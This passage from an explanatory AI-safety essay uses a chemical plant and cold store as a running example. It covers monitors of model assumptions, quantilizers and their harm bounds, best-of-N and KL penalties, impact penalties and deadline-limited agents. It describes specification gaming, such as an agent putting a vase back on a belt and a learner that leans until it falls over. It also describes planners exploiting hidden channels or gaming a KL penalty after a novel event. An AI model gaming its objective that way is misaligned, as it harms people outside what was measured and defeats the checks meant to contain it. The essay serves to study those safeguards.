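Mitsch and Platzer extend their method to imprecise sensors, to machinery that doesn't carry out the controller's commands exactly, and to variables that no sensor can measure. For unmeasured variables, the monitor has to draw indirect conclusions from changes in the measured ones. But the model still contains these unmeasured variables. A variable missing from the model affects the monitor only if it disturbs something the monitor measures.

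Monitoring the model's assumptions, as well as its outputs, gives earlier warnings. Zou gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated for particular visibility and sensor quality. On the road, the vehicle has to check whether those assumptions still hold and, if they don't, work out what that means for safety. She argues that today's world models usually omit operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependences, and that safety work needs models that include them explicitly. Her group at York proposes "Structural Causal World Models" for this purpose.

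At the cold store, this would mean measuring the temperature of the cooling water, because the model assumes it is 20 °C. The thermometer would read 29.6 °C soon after the load went up, well before the medicines warmed. A program could list every constant in a model as a possible place for a sensor, which makes frozen constants the easiest undeclared channels to monitor. Someone still has to work out what a deviation means. The water has never been at exactly 20 °C with the reactor running, and an alarm set at 21 °C would have sounded every day for years when the medicines were in no danger.

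If the warm water kills fish in the river, the readings from both buildings will still match the model's predictions. The monitor would correctly report that the guarantee holds, because the guarantee covers only the reactor and the store. Detecting the harm requires someone who sees the river and can report a problem, such as an angler with a phone number to call. Complaints can reveal harm that nobody thought to measure, but they can be slow. The makers of valsartan learned about NDMA from a customer's complaint more than six years after they approved the new process.

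## Limiting how hard the planner searches

Inspections, experiments and monitors help only with harm that somebody thinks of or measures. Mild optimization instead restricts the planner so that its plans stay close to what people already do. This can limit harm through undeclared channels without anyone having to identify them.

### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). A q-quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution D, such as the probability that the site's operators would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q as measured by probability under D, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. If q is 1, it imitates the operators, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a planner that always chooses the highest-scoring plan the operators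 might have chosen.

Each plan in the top fraction has its base probability divided by q, and every other plan has probability zero. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer picks plan a therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves this for a plan right at the cutoff. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does by any route, with c(a) ≥ 0. Then

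E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q.

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows the harm function c. For example, if 1 in 100,000 of the operators' plans would spoil the medicines, a 0.01-quantilizer spoils them with probability at most 1 in 1,000, whether through the cooling loop, the maintenance crew or a channel nobody has identified.

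If 1 plan in 1,000 uses a hidden channel that raises its score, a maximizer choosing the best of 10,000 candidates will almost certainly pick a plan that uses it. A 0.01-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1 per cent of candidates, will pick such a plan at most 10 per cent of the time, however many candidates it ranks.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee scores higher. To keep the guarantee, a planner can't choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as the base does, because all the harm might lie in that plan. The planner scores highest by giving each plan this maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities add up to 1. Plans that differ only in a hidden variable have the same score and can tie at the cutoff. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the probability among tied plans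 in proportion to the base, which preserves the guarantee.

### A base of past plans

Suppose the site's past loads are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 MW. A 0.01-quantilizer with this base runs the reactor between 0.995 and 1 MW. It never chooses 2 MW, because the operators never did, and the medicines stay cold even though nobody knows about the loop. At £500 per megawatt-hour, it earns about £499 an hour. The operators averaged £375, and the site could safely earn at most about £525. But if the store had a better chiller that made 2 MW safe, the quantilizer would still stop at 1 MW and give up half the possible income.

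The base has to reflect what the operators would do in today's conditions. They tend to cut the load in hot weather, when the intake water may be at 22 °C and the chiller can tolerate only about 0.63 MW. A quantilizer that ignored the weather and drew from the whole record could pick 1 MW on such a day and spoil the medicines.

Filtering plans with a verifier before applying a quantilizer can also weaken the quantilizer's limit on how much more likely a plan can become. If the verifier removes 90 per cent of the base plans and the quantilizer takes the top 1 per cent of the rest, each selected plan can become 1,000 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, instead of 100 times. The site can avoid this by ranking rejected plans last and taking the top 1 per cent of the original base.

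### How much anyone knows about the base

The bound is a multiple of the base's harm, so someone has to estimate that harm. Ten years of daily plans without spoiled medicines are 3,650 trials. If the days are independent, this limits the daily rate to about 1 in 1,200 with 95 per cent confidence. With q = 0.01, the bound is 100 times that rate, or at most about 8 per cent a day. Showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 from experience alone would take more than 800 years. For harm that nobody recorded, such as dead fish in the river, the bound means only that the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much as the operators did.

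A quantilizer can also do harm even if past plans did none on balance. Suppose 99 per cent of past plans had a hidden benefit worth £100 each, and the highest-scoring 1 per cent did hidden harm worth £9,900 each. The average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer chooses only from the harmful plans. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee. Safety engineers would therefore have to count the harms without subtracting the benefits.

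### Early experiments and recent theory

The early tests were small. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent visits every state, then stays in one picked at random from those that appeared to give high reward. It loses little if few states give false rewards. A chemical plant can't use this method, because some of the states it would have to visit spoil the medicines.

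Carey tried quantilizers on three games in which the score was a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than ordinary learners in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee.

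Language models often draw N answers and return the one that a learned scorer rates highest, a method called best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that this method can return only answers the base model can produce. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that it makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, so this limit loosens as the search grows.

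Sriraman and Block's alternative to best-of-N is to draw N answers and return a random one from the best N/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. This caps any answer's probability at M times its base probability, however large N is. With 10,000 draws and M = 100, the chosen answer outscores a random base answer about 99.5 per cent of the time. Best-of-100 has the same cap and reaches 99.0 per cent with a hundredth of the draws. Sriraman and Block expect most users to stay with best-of-N for this kind of reason. They judge methods by how often an answer beats a reference answer, and a rare disaster barely changes that figure, so their optimality results don't settle which method is safer.

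Many developers keep a model close to its base model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. This average can be modest even when the ratio for a rare plan is huge. Going by the formulas in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), if the range of rewards is ten times the weight of the penalty, a plan can become e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. With a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead, the ratio stays around 10, up to a constant factor.

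Sampling and ranking are easy, but sampling requires a base model. Training a network to act as a quantilizer by itself is an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

### When the base is a prediction or the product of a search

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. A model trained to predict what the operators would do is the obvious source, but it can predict well without being a good operator itself.

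*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates. For each hypothesis about the operators, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the fitting of a larger feed valve, and from then on predicts that they will maximize the score. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the predictor must give the second hypothesis some weight, and more if the event and the score are simple to describe. A planner held close to this predictor by a KL penalty can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly the highest possible score while incurring little penalty.

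The theorem's limit on that cost doesn't depend on the amount of training data. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

A quantilizer has the same weakness. Suppose the new valve arrives and the predictor then gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a load of 2 MW, which the operators would never choose. If plans with that load score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one 10 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited the probability its base model still gave to simple behaviour, though the result was bad rather than catastrophic. They propose a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no one can yet compute the ideal version, and they had no way to test the proposal.

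A base that comes from an earlier search is worse still, because the factors multiply. Suppose the company updates its base each year with the plans its 0.01-quantilizer chose the year before. A harm's probability can rise from 1 in 100,000 originally to 1 in 1,000 in the first year and 1 in 10 in the second. In the third year the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The same thing happens if the base is a language model that others have already trained to produce high-scoring plans.

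A quantilizer might also delegate its task to a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, points out that the bound covers this too if such delegation has low probability under the base distribution. But engineers at a chemical works run optimization software every day, so "run the solver and do what it recommends" may be an ordinary plan there. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor.

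### Repeated use and many planners

Suppose a pump in the cooling loop can withstand a day at close to 1 MW but fails after ten such days in a row. The operators run the reactor that hard on one day in 100, at random, so the chance that they do so on ten given days is 1 in 10²⁰. A 0.01-quantilizer runs it that hard every day and breaks the pump. On any one day, the quantilizer is 100 times as likely as the operators to do this, which is within its limit, but over ten given days it is 100¹⁰ times as likely to do so every day.

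Quantilizing over the whole ten-day plan fixes this by bringing the factor back to 100, but it also weakens the search. The best 1 per cent of the operators' ten-day plans average about 0.87 MW, not 1 MW, because even a good run includes some quiet days. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions over many steps, and describes the result as a generalization of repeated quantilization under an assumption of cost independence. Harm that builds up from day to day, as in the pump, violates such an assumption.

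Many planners acting at once cause the same problem. If ten sites each independently place an unusually large feed order on one day in 100, all ten almost never do so on the same day. Ten quantilizers that rely on the same price forecast could all do so whenever the forecast is low. To keep the factor at 100 for the whole group, someone would have to choose the ten orders jointly.

### Impact penalties

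Other researchers subtract a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states harder to reach. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 otherwise. If b is the state that would have followed from doing nothing, the penalty for ending up in s is

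(1/n) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all n states x.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), uses goals instead of states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could still achieve goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

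summed over a set of goals that can be random. It applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from gaining power.

Both methods first worked in gridworlds, simple games on a board of squares. Krakovna and colleagues found that the comparison matters as much as the penalty. In one game the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in that world. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoids this. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then used a single random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

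Unlike the state in the gridworlds, the site's declared model doesn't include everything the agent could break. Suppose the model has two states, low load and high load, and the reactor can always switch between them. Moving to high load makes no state unreachable, so the penalty is zero. A model that also recorded whether the medicines were good or spoiled would have four states. Once the medicines spoiled, two of the four would be unreachable, so the penalty would be 0.5.

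A penalty computed from declared variables is the same for two plans that differ only in a hidden variable. It can still help when the hidden effect grows with a declared one. Suppose the site subtracts λ(L − 0.75)² from its hourly income of 500L, where L is the load in megawatts and 0.75 is the usual load. The best load is then 0.75 + 250/λ. With λ = 1,000 this is 1 MW and the medicines stay cold, but with λ = 200 it is 2 MW and they get too warm. The medicines are safe only if λ is above about 830, and calculating that threshold requires knowing the chiller's limit. A penalty can also do harm when reducing a declared effect increases a hidden one, as can happen with the noise of the cooling fans and the heat in the loop.

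### Comparing a plan with doing nothing

One of Ammann's example specifications for ARIA's programme is a related comparison, an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". One natural reading is a limit on the difference between the probability of harm with the plan and without it.

Let h be the real probability of harm, m the model's estimate and e = h − m the error. Then

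h(plan) − h(nothing) = [m(plan) − m(nothing)] + [e(plan) − e(nothing)].

Errors that are the same in both cases cancel out. If the model leaves out a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would destroy the medicines whatever the reactor does, the difference between them is still correct. A verifier therefore no longer needs to account for everything that might go wrong at the store.

The errors don't cancel when the plan changes the hidden variable through an undeclared channel, because the error then differs between acting and not acting. In the store's model, the medicines are equally safe with the reactor off or at 2 MW, so the estimated difference is zero, but in reality the plan spoils them.

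Background errors can also fail to cancel if the condition the model gets wrong makes the system more sensitive. Suppose the model omits a hot summer that warms the intake water to 22 °C. The store is still fine with the reactor off, but a load of 1 MW is too much.

Someone also has to define what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the reactor at its usual load, the comparison leaves out the effects that load already has on the river. If it means switching the reactor off, the comparison counts effects that people have accepted for years against the plan. Two plans that each give the maintenance crew a tolerable amount of extra work can also do serious harm together, so each plan has to be compared with a baseline in which the other goes ahead.

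### Time limits in the open agency architecture

Before ARIA's programme, Dalrymple had proposed an "open agency architecture", in which AI systems help people build a large formal world model and then search for plans that provably meet a specification in it. Kolly and Segerie, who explained the proposal with his help, describe several limits on the agents that carry out a plan, the main one being time. An agent's reward turns negative after a deadline unless the agent shuts down in an orderly way. A high-level agent might get a week and the narrow agents it directs a minute each, after which people can start again if they dislike the result. Ideally, the design would also confine each agent to one subsystem, require several agents to agree, and have them respect the boundaries of existing people and organizations.

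This is mild optimization in a different sense from quantilizing. Inside the model, a learning algorithm still searches for the highest reward it can get, so it could run the reactor at 2 MW during its week. The deadline removes the incentive for plans that would increase reward only after the week ends, such as bankrupting the tablet maker to get cheaper feed for the rest of the year.

A deadline also limits harm that builds up slowly. The store takes about twelve hours to warm past its limit, so an agent that acts for one minute and then restores the old load can't spoil the medicines. But an agent can place a feed order in a minute, and the order still raises the price after the agent shuts down. Kolly and Segerie list as a hypothesis that researchers can find training methods that reliably make agents respect deadlines.

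### The cost in performance

Kolly and Segerie also object that the whole architecture has a "high alignment tax", meaning that AI costs much more to build with it than without it. They estimate that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Quantilizers are far cheaper to build, but they lose performance on every plan.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the base does harm 1 time in 100,000, and the harm is as large as the bound allows. The company carries out one plan a day.

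| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base | Chance of harm per plan | Chance of a month without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 10 | 4% |

From each row to the next, the score rises by less and the risk grows tenfold. A quantilizer therefore works well when useful plans are common in the base and harmful ones are rare, but it is poorly suited to finding something new. Reaching a plan that the operators would choose one time in a million requires a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times as much harm as the operators' own plans would cause.

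*Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until a failure, which may be sudden. A manager who divides q by ten after every month without an incident would probably get through the first three settings in the table safely, then lose the medicines within weeks of choosing the fourth.
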